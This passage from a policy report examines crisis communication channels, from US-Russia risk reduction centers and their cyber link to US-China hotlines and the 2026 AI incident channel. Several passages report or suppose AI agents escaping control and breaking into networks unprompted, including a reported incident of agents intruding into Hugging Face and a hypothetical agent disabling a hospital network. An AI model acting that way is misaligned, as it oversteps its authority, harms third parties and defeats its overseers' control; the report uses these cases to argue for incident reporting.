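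Miller still considers a hotline a sensible insurance policy, because it costs little and might help avert an enormous disaster. The same argument applies to the centers, which may also be less prone to misuse. A leader can put threats in a hotline message but not in a launch form, which has no field for them. Unscheduled messages lack this protection, and the September 11 case cannot show how often governments would use them to reassure and how often to apply pressure.

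### What would test the claim better

According to the public record, the centers have delivered large numbers of routine notices and, at least once, carried a reassuring message when a military link had failed. It is not known whether they have ever stopped a crisis from growing.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The American center could publish how long it takes to translate and distribute notices, and how many miss their deadlines, without revealing the notices' contents. The two governments could also hold unannounced drills. The Washington center would send a practice message about an imaginary launch, and the Moscow center would record when the duty officer at a radar station could correctly repeat the launch's date and area. This would test the step that failed in 1995, which the tests of the line every two hours don't cover.

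A declassified list of unscheduled messages since 1988 would show whether the September 11 message was typical. The list would need to include the replies and, ideally, the receiving government's internal discussion. Russian records from that day could show whether commanders were worried about the American alert before the message arrived, and whether they believed the message.

The most direct test would compare how warning crews react to announced and unannounced launches. If unannounced launches regularly set off higher alerts than similar announced ones, that would be good evidence that notices prevent false alarms. Governments hold records of these reactions but are unlikely to release them, since they would reveal what the radars can detect. Another test would compare the years before and after the New START notices ended in 2023, but the war in Ukraine changed so much else that the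 effect of losing the notices would be hard to isolate.

Researchers could get around some of this secrecy with simulated crises. They would randomly give some teams a staffed link to the other side, then compare how often teams with and without the link escalated. They could also vary whether the teams had exchanged routine notices before the crisis, which would test the main difference between a center and a hotline. Players know that nobody will die, so the results would not settle how real leaders behave, but such games are cheap enough to repeat many times.

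## The 2013 extension to computer incidents

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the centers for messages about serious computer incidents. This is the closest precedent for an AI channel because it covered software, which satellites can't photograph and inspectors can't count. American officials had first thought of the channel as a link with China as well as Russia, according to a 2012 news report reproduced by The Verge Today, but the talks with Beijing moved more slowly. The plan left out ordinary online crime and identity theft.

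### What goes through which link

The 2013 measures set up three links, described in The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

| Link | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | Continuing exchange of technical data about malware and other threats that seem to come from the other country |
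| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The duty officers in Washington and Moscow | Formal inquiries about incidents "of national concern" |
| Voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Managing a crisis that a computer incident has caused |

Suppose technicians find malicious software at an American water company, and the software is contacting a server in Russia. US-CERT could send the server's address to the Russian team, which could look into it or block it. If the same software began shutting down pumps in several cities, the State Department could use the center to ask Moscow formally what it knew. The voice line would be for the next stage, when the White House was considering how to respond.

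The voice line is part of the leaders' hotline system. Chris Painter, then the State Department's senior official for cyber issues, recalled in The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar* that the Russians had wanted the line, and said that somebody always answers. The two presidents also created a working group to assess new threats and propose joint measures. It first met in Washington that November.

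The centers already handled launch notices, in which a government reports its own plans. In a cyber inquiry, a government instead describes something that has happened to it and asks a country it may suspect for an explanation. The sender lacks the most important facts, which the receiver may want to hide.

### Twenty-six notices in six years

The American center has handled very few cyber notices. In their appendix, Gottemoeller and Zhukov count notices exchanged with Russia together with those under a similar OSCE arrangement. The yearly figures for 2017 to 2022 are 4, 4, 14, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 26. Over the same period the center handled 12,892 New START notices, almost 500 times as many.

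Fourteen of the cyber notices, more than half, went in one direction in a single year. The combined figures do not show how many of the 26 passed between Washington and Moscow.

A low count could mean that few incidents were serious enough, or that governments preferred other routes. Putin's figures suggest the latter. At a June 2021 news conference, reproduced in ginoworld (2021), *News conference following Russia-US talks*, he said that Russia had answered all 12 American inquiries about cyberattacks since the start of 2020. He said Russia had sent "the relevant US agency" 45 inquiries in 2020 and 35 in the first half of 2021, and had received no replies. The 45 inquiries from 2020 alone outnumber all the cyber notices the American center recorded in six years. If Putin's figures are right, most of the Russian inquiries must have gone by another route, perhaps between the computer emergency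 teams.

### The warning of October 2016

The United States first used the centers' cyber link on October 31, 2016, eight days before its presidential election. Hackers had stolen and leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee, and someone had been scanning state election systems. The White House later confirmed that it had contacted Moscow about the election systems, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog.

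Press accounts called the link the "red phone", and Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described it as an ordinary line for calls between heads of state. VOA rated Peskov's description false. The message was written, and NBC Philadelphia explains that the line carries emails and attachments. Two former White House staff members told The Daily Beast that officials also used a voice line to discuss the election with the Kremlin.

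According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the message was the last of at least five direct warnings to Moscow about the election. John Brennan, the CIA director, had raised the matter with the head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) on August 4, and Obama had confronted Putin in person on September 5. On October 7 Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter from Obama that described possible economic consequences. The US government publicly blamed Russia for the stolen emails the same day.

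The October 31 message was slow to prepare, and a faster link would have saved almost none of the time. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told The Daily Beast that officials, including several cabinet members, discussed for weeks when and how to contact Moscow. Staff members settled the wording and fitted it into a template that the two countries had already agreed on. The center sent the message and told Daniel's team that it had arrived, and a reply came a couple of days later.

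The message referred to the public statement of October 7 and to the scanning of election systems. According to NBC, it also included the sentence "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace". In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016), NBC reported that a senior intelligence official thought the message "muddled" because it drew no clear line and named no consequences.

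The Russians also found the message vague. Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of the Security Council, said that it repeated media reports and that specific internet addresses arrived only in early 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). Khramov wanted evidence that technicians could check, whereas the American official had wanted a clearer threat. The White House was using a channel for inquiries to deliver a warning, and the message did not work very well as an inquiry or as a warning.

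The Senate committee, which obtained the messages from the State Department in 2018, counted eight, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The Americans sent more technical details, and Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. Daniel remembered the exchange ending after Moscow asked for more information, but the committee's count is more reliable than his memory because it worked from the documents. Some of the eight messages may also be among the 26 notices in the appendix, since the exchange seems to have continued into 2017.

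The message probably did not change what Russia did. Rice told the committee that Russia could have done more before the election and chose not to, which suggested to her that American deterrence "had some effect", but she could not be certain and was talking about all the warnings together. Her more modest reason for using the centers was that Russian officials often complained that Washington did not raise such matters through official channels, and a message through the centers answered that complaint.

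The two governments then argued about whether to publish the exchange. In December 2018 the deputy director of the FSB's computer-incident center offered to release all of it if Washington agreed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election Interference, Official Says* (2018). Washington refused, calling the material sensitive. Russia's special representative for information security complained about the refusal in The Jakarta Post's *How absurd Russia's cyberattack on US* (2019). He wrote that the two governments had used the channel "more than once" since 2013, but he described only the case of the American election.

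### The SolarWinds notice

The other known use was a warning to third countries. In 2020 hackers broke into US government agencies through Orion, a widely used network management program from the American company SolarWinds. The American center's director told Gottemoeller and Zhukov that the United States reported the attack to its OSCE partners, the first use of that organization's arrangement for cyber notices.

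They date this to the fall of 2020. It was probably very late in the fall, because CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did not declare an emergency until December 13, according to its *Supply Chain Compromise*. American media began reporting the break-ins at about that time, so the partners may have learned the basic facts from the news.

The OSCE's own secure network has around 150 terminals in the capitals of almost all its 57 member states, according to OSCE's *Communications Network*. Russia is a member, but no public record shows whether it received the notice. Its embassy in Washington denied involvement and, in a statement quoted in Interfax's *Russia does not conduct offensive operations in cyber domain*, said the United States had never answered Putin's September proposal to restore cooperation on information security.

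Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the American center's role in this arrangement as sharing data on who carried out an attack. The partners probably most urgently needed to know which versions were affected and how to limit the damage. CISA knew of only one way to limit it, which was to disconnect the affected devices. A government could act on this information without deciding whether to blame Russia.

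### Why the link was hard to use

The hardest problem was attribution. *Accusations of cyberattacks* (2022), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, contrasts cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. It is clear who controls a missile silo or a fleet, but anyone who wanted to frame Russia could rent a server in a Russian data center and attack from there. A server's location is indeed weak evidence of who is using it, though the argument is also convenient for Moscow. Investigators need other evidence, which takes time to gather. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, told the Senate committee that the administration had still not decided on October 1, 2016, whether to blame Russia publicly. Daniel added that American intelligence agencies often disagree about how confident such a statement should sound, which causes further delay.

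Attribution is also politically disputed. In a Newsweek interview reproduced in NAMIB's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), a Russian diplomat rejected what he called "political attribution" and wanted the two countries' agencies to investigate incidents directly. This would suit an attack by a criminal gang that neither government protects, but if the suspect is a government, its own agencies would be investigating it. In 2016, the body that analyzed the American data for Russia belonged to the FSB, a Russian intelligence service.

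Secrecy made the problem worse, because Washington would have had to show Moscow how it knew who the hackers were, and a guilty government could have used that information to hide better next time. The same concern slowed the public accusation, as officials wanted to reveal as much as they could without exposing the agencies' sources. Both countries also hack each other to spy. A missile test is still useful if the government announces it a day ahead, but an announced intrusion would fail. Launch notices therefore had no cyber equivalent, and governments could only ask questions afterward.

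The 2013 extension also did not require either country to report anything. In the joint statement reproduced by The White House (2013), the presidents "authorized" the use of the centers for urgent messages about computer incidents. The White House fact sheet lists no reportable events and sets no deadline for sending or answering an inquiry. The OSCE's 16 cyber measures are political commitments and are not legally binding, according to OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. Their text, in the Cyber Policy Portal, calls for governments to name contact points "voluntarily" and to share lists of their national terms, because they have no agreed vocabulary. Washington and Moscow also lacked agreed terms. Former American officials told The Daily Beast that they used "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of computer systems, while the Russians used a much broader definition that included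 monitoring what private citizens wrote.

Because neither country had to report computer incidents, the officials who handled them got little practice working with each other. The centers' duty officers exchanged treaty notices every day but could not judge whether a list of internet addresses was convincing. Luke Dembosky, a former Justice Department official who had worked in Moscow, said there was "little-to-no cooperation on the day-to-day stuff". Russia's special representative agreed with him and other former American officials that emergency lines do not work well unless the people who run them also talk regularly.

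The two governments tried regular talks again in 2021 through a group under their national security councils. Russia credits the group with eliminating the hacking gang REvil, and the two sides exchanged lists of critical infrastructure. In TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*, Khramov said the United States left the group and closed a communication channel in the spring of 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. He did not identify the channel, but it cannot have been the centers' main link, which was still carrying New START notices. Interfax (2025) reported that Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it and followed a 1999 treaty on legal assistance.

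### AI accidents compared with attacks

Some of these difficulties come from deliberate attacks and would matter much less in an accident. If an AI system built by an American company broke into a Chinese network without anyone's orders, the company would probably have records showing that the system was its own. Washington would also have a reason to admit it quickly, because Beijing might otherwise retaliate. A government that has ordered an attack usually has an incentive to deny responsibility, and the victim then turns to threats, as the White House did in 2016.

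Attribution would still be a problem whenever the victim noticed first. Chinese technicians who saw an intrusion from a rented server, perhaps in a third country, could not tell from the address whether a person or an AI system was behind it, or whose system it was. They might not even recognize an intrusion. Deep Cuts' *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2022) warns that in a crisis a government could mistake a technical failure in its nuclear command systems for an attack, and escalate. An inquiry through a staffed center could help if the other government could get the answer from its companies in time.

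An admission would establish whose system it was but not whether the intrusion was intended, since a government that had ordered it could also call it an accident. A claim of accident would be more believable if the sender helped stop the system, for instance by shutting it down or handing over the addresses it was using, because an attacker would be reluctant to do either.

Secrecy would also recur, but the sender would be protecting its own technology rather than the sources behind an accusation. A full account of how an AI system escaped its controls could reveal how capable it was, or a weakness that others could exploit. The SolarWinds case suggests that a first notice could avoid some of this by naming the affected software and explaining how to block it, without saying why it failed. The 1988 launch agreement makes a similar compromise by letting the sender name a sea without giving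 the submarine's position.

Governments would also more readily accept a duty to report AI accidents than one to report attacks. No government will promise to report its own spying, but START I required each side to report missiles lost in accidents, even if it did not yet know the cause.

The distinction between accidents and attacks is least helpful when an accident happens during a secret operation. Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI system to copy files from a foreign ministry, and the system also disables a hospital network it was never told to touch. The damage is accidental, but reporting it would mean admitting the espionage. The agency would have the same reasons to stay silent as any other hacker, even though a quick warning could help the hospital.

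## Crisis lines between the United States and China

A quick warning about an accident helps only if someone in the other capital accepts it. The United States and China have had a direct line for urgent calls since 1998. Chinese leaders have refused or delayed calls in several crises, as American officials often complain, but they have also taken some. China also exchanges routine military notices with Russia under agreements from the 1990s.

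### The leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger suggested a link between US and Chinese leaders in 1971 but got no reply, according to Witherspoon and colleagues. Negotiations began in earnest only after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, and the two governments signed a hotline agreement in April 1998, according to FAS. The hotline carries voice, unlike the 1963 Washington–Moscow link.

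The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defense ministries. The Pentagon announced the agreement on February 29, 2008, after years of talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates tested the line that April with a short call congratulating his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, according to DVIDS's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008). Under the agreement, a request from the Pentagon goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the compound in Beijing where China's top leaders work. That office forwards it to military headquarters or the defense ministry.

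The 48 hours' notice often mentioned in descriptions of the link is required only in normal times. In a crisis, either side may ask for a call without notice under an annex that the two sides agreed in 2015 and the University of Southern California has published. The procedure is voluntary, but the other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and the two should try to complete the call within 48 hours of the request. If the person requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone more junior.

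The annex allows the reply to be positive or negative, so a ministry that declines a call in writing within a day has followed the rules. The request contains little information beyond the caller, the person wanted, the reason and a proposed time. A launch notice, by contrast, delivers its information even if nobody in the other capital wants to talk.

### The maritime talks and newer arrangements

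The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 19, 1998, set up meetings about safety at sea and in the air but no emergency line. FAS's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, led on both sides by an admiral or general. Experts meet in working groups, and either side can propose a special meeting on a particular problem. Both sides must agree on the agenda, and a side that cannot take part need only say so in writing. Around 2020, disputes over the agenda stopped the annual meetings. They have since resumed, most recently in Shanghai on November 18–20, 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

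In Shanghai the two militaries reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, which come from one of two nonbinding memoranda the countries concluded in 2014. The other, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), is their closest equivalent to the notices Washington and Moscow exchange. The following year the two sides discussed adding an annex on missile launches, but in 2024 Maloney was still arguing for a launch agreement with China.

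Military contacts were fairly active in late 2026. By early September, the Chinese commander whose area includes Taiwan had held a first bilateral meeting with the American commander for the Pacific, in Canada, according to the Chinese news report *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么 建立机制降低风险* (2026). Later that month, at the summit that produced the AI incident channel, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported that the two countries would speed up this work.

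Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications, which dates from 2020, met for the fourth time on November 2–3. The group discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, however, a memorandum on preventing military incidents was progressing slowly. Церковный's Russian summary, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), says the South China Morning Post blamed disagreements inside the American administration. If so, Beijing did not cause this delay.

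### What happened in four crises

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Jiang was reachable, since he spoke with President Boris Yeltsin over the Chinese–Russian hotline that same week. Witherspoon and colleagues write that Clinton received no reply. But they also cite Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who credits an eventual call between Clinton and Jiang with changing how they handled the crisis.

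On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 intelligence aircraft near the island of Hainan. Freeman and McFarland write that the American ambassador tried to call the Chinese foreign ministry, and that the Americans waited about 12 hours for an answer. Witherspoon and colleagues also report the 12-hour wait for the ministry, but they write that the Americans were using the Defense Telephone Link, which did not open until 2008. The incident is therefore good evidence that the ministry was slow to respond, but it doesn't show how well the Defense Telephone Link works.

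The crisis of August 2022 began when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China held a week of military exercises around the island and for the first time fired ballistic missiles over it. Freeman and McFarland report that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts during the visit.

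The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute that interviewed 33 former Biden administration officials, confirms that Beijing cut military communications after Pelosi arrived. One official complained that "the Chinese just wouldn't answer the phone", including at times of military tension. The institute's account of the visit does not mention the calls by Austin and Milley, so the evidence for those is weaker than for the general break in communications.

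A conversation would probably not have prevented this crisis, because neither government had misread the other. Chinese officials had warned Washington about the visit in public and in private, and American intelligence agencies expected a furious response. The silence was dangerous because a missile might go astray or two aircraft might collide during the exercises, and the commanders had no agreed way to sort out such an accident.

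The February 2023 refusal is the best documented of the four. A Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on January 28, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. Freeman and McFarland write that Austin then asked for a call over the Defense Telephone Link and that the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, refused. The Chinese ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". A former official gave the Carnegie Endowment almost the same explanation and said Beijing had also turned down Milley. Both accounts describe China refusing a call for a stated reason, rather than leaving it unanswered.

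Less senior officials were talking throughout. Chinese officials said that the balloon had no military purpose and had drifted off course by accident, and that the Americans should not overreact by shooting it down. Pentagon officials did not believe it was civilian, but they had tracked it from its launch on Hainan and agreed that the drift was accidental. China could have warned Washington when the wind took the balloon toward Alaska, but it would then have had to explain what the balloon was for.

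### Calls that went through

The two defense ministers spoke by telephone on August 6, 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Dr. Mark T. Esper's Telephone Call* (2020). Relations were poor that year, and Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. That fall, Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Milley used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of Beijing's concerns.

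American officials have sometimes reached the Chinese military indirectly. In 2009 five Chinese vessels shadowed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea. The US Pacific Command called the American embassy in Beijing, the embassy called the Chinese foreign ministry, and the ministry called the military. The calls ended the incident, but relaying messages this way would be far too slow if the two governments had only minutes.

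China also complains of unanswered calls, saying that it could not reach the United States when US Starlink satellites came close to its space station. Washington denies that Chinese officials tried any official channel. Beijing then proposed a direct line for such encounters, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of hotlines.

Contact between the defense ministers has also depended on the state of the relationship. They spoke in April 2024 after a long freeze, according to Robertson's *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (2024). That November, the Chinese minister declined a meeting, the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024).

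### Why Beijing refuses calls

Part of the explanation is that Chinese officers lack the authority to talk. According to Witherspoon and colleagues, the military is not allowed to communicate with foreign forces in a crisis until party leaders have agreed on what it will say. Freeman and McFarland think reaching that agreement can take days or longer, and that an official who spoke to the Americans too soon could face accusations of foreign influence. Even the defense minister, whom Washington usually calls, is outside the military chain of command.

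A lack of authority is consistent with the long wait in 2001. Wu found that the foreign ministry did not always know what the military had been doing, and that decisions needed the approval of the Standing Committee, the party's highest body. But a lack of authority cannot explain the 1999 case, because Jiang himself was the top leader.

A government may also stay silent deliberately, since one that wants its rival to worry has little reason to offer reassurance within the hour. American officials told the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing treated conversations as gifts or as "rewards for good behavior". In 2022 Beijing suspended talks on climate and drug trafficking as well as military talks, although climate negotiators had no part in the crisis. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage.

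China has also failed to take calls from other countries. During a border conflict in 1969, Chinese operators refused to connect Soviet callers to Mao Zedong because they considered the callers "revisionists". Vietnamese officials got no answer in 2014, during a dispute over Chinese vessels in the South China Sea. The United States has broken off contacts too. According to Wu, it eventually suspended all contacts with China, including academic visits, after the 2001 collision.

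A third reason, given by Chinese officials, is that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China. Freeman and McFarland compare this to the view that seatbelts encourage people to speed. In talks with the Biden administration, the Chinese side argued that the best way to reduce the danger was for American forces to leave the region. The argument has some merit, because the United States may well run more patrols off the Chinese coast if safe procedures make them less risky. But it is a better reason to refuse to build a line than to ignore calls on an existing one, and China keeps negotiating new lines. Freeman and McFarland believe it does so mainly because the negotiations help repair relations after a crisis.

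Deliberate silence best explains the cases of 1999, 2022 and 2023, while officials' lack of authority to respond probably explains most of the delay in 2001. The successful call of 2020 suggests that Beijing is likely to answer when it wants the information a caller is offering. Chinese leaders feared an attack then, and Milley was offering them such information. In 2023 they had nothing to fear from the loss of a balloon and could expect mostly complaints.

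### The notices China exchanges with Russia

China has accepted routine military notices from a former enemy. In 1996 and 1997 it signed two agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which acted as one party. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the 1996 agreement limits the size, location and purpose of military exercises near the border and requires a yearly exchange of data on certain troops and border guards. They write that the 1997 agreement reduces forces within 100 kilometers of the border, allows only defensive ones there, and provides for four inspections a year.

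China and Russia also agreed in October 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and they extended that agreement for ten years in December 2020. The agreement closely resembles the US–Soviet launch agreement of 1988. The two countries have a military hotline as well, according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

These agreements are strong evidence that the Chinese system can handle routine notices, even about missiles. They are weaker evidence that China would exchange such notices with the United States. Beijing signed them while its relations with Moscow were improving, and no serious quarrel between the two has tested them since. The border agreements also limit the forces on both sides, which is what Chinese officials say they want from Washington. An American offer to exchange notices while keeping every ship and aircraft where it is would look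 to them like another attempt to make those deployments safer without reducing them.

China may not have needed a new office for this work, because the border agreements let the parties send notices through diplomatic channels or by other agreed means. Chinese embassies and ministries may handle these notices along with their other business. That arrangement would be adequate for yearly data but not for a warning that must reach the right person at night.

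### Whether routine notices would get around the problem

A preauthorized notice would address the lack of authority, because party leaders would need to approve it only once, during calm negotiations. Freeman and McFarland favor a related idea from Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without replying to it. The operators in Washington and Moscow already acknowledge messages this way.

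In 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, confirmed that it had received radio messages asking for the drone back, and then ignored the request. The crew evidently felt free to confirm receipt, but this did not help the United States recover the drone. Confirmation would be much more useful to a government reporting an accident, since the main purpose of a warning is to make sure the other side receives it.

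It is less clear that routine notices would prevent deliberate silence, because Beijing has often cut routine contacts too. After an American arms sale to Taiwan in 2008, it canceled working-level talks on the two militaries' published reports and postponed scheduled dialogues on weapons proliferation, according to Pacific Forum. But those were visits and meetings, which governments cancel partly because people notice. Stopping an exchange of forms between two duty officers would be a poor public protest because few people would see it.

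Since 2023, Russia has withheld its New START reports but kept sending launch notices, which also protect the sender. China would probably make a similar distinction. It would have good reason to tell the United States that an intrusion into an American network was an accident, because silence could bring retaliation, but less reason to keep sending regular data about its AI systems. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance in nuclear matters. China may take the same view of AI.

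The best available test is the 2014 memorandum on major military activities, which set up notices between the two countries well before the crises of 2022 and 2023. Under the 2015 annex, the two ministries should count each year's notices and calls at their annual defense policy talks. The 19th round took place in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). If Chinese notices kept arriving after Pelosi's visit, while Austin and Milley could not get through, the case for a center would be much stronger. If the notices stopped along with the calls, a better form would probably not have helped. Late notices would suggest that officers were still asking their superiors before sending each one.

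## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026 and proposals for staffing it

The United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel after just two rounds of official AI talks, in May 2024 and September 2026. Their public statements about the channel total a few sentences. Researchers have proposed much more detailed designs, including one that takes its staffing plan directly from the nuclear centers. Neither government has said it will use any of them.

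### Geneva in 2024 and Beijing in 2026

The first round of AI talks took place in Geneva, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a White House technology official and an acting special envoy from the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one.

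The Americans sent technical experts to the talks and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), calls this a mismatch. But the Chinese science ministry and internet regulator also took part, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, so a lack of technical knowledge may not have been the main problem. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things, with China treating the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, much like earlier climate talks, and Washington wanting a specialized discussion of safety risks.

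Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks then lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have permanent offices, have kept operating through every change of president since Reagan.

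Interest revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this the turning point. President Trump visited Beijing in May, and *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu 2026) reports that he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

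For much of that time it was unclear who would attend. In July the press reported that Bessent would lead the American side. Reuters named Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy and sits on the Communist Party's highest body, as a possible Chinese participant, but Beijing sent Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs its economic negotiations. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

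### The New York talks and the September agreement

Bessent and He met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and talked for about eight hours, mostly about trade. Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for an AI incident that "rises up to a national security level", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters, and the official Chinese summary mentioned only a dialogue on issues related to AI.

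Bessent described the channel as an emergency hotline in a television interview, which the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 covered in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He said the two sides wanted to discuss protocols for the main risks, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks.

He was thinking of an incident in July, when 700 agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without anyone directing them. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company's network, Beijing would have had to work out whether the United States was attacking, and Washington would have needed a quick way to explain.

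Trump and Xi met at the White House four days after the New York talks. On September 25, Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that day, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list on September 26. The table compares the American wording, as reported in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

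| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

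The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said instead that China takes the American position seriously and respects the American term, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Chinese officials continued to use the term "AI" afterward.

The difference probably doesn't matter much for now, because the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. It could cause trouble later if someone reads the term literally, since a malfunctioning military drone is an AI incident by most definitions, but few people would call the drone superintelligent. Neither statement defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

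Both governments also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for that, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An incident channel between the two capitals does not require them to settle their disagreement about global rules.

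### What happened in November

Bessent described his plans for the next round in New York on November 10. He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also repeated that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

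According to EconoTimes, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On this reading, an AI alert would resemble a launch notice, because each government would report on systems from its own country. Such alerts would not cover the Lawfare scenario of a dangerous system in a third country.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Washington had just tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier summits, not this one. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

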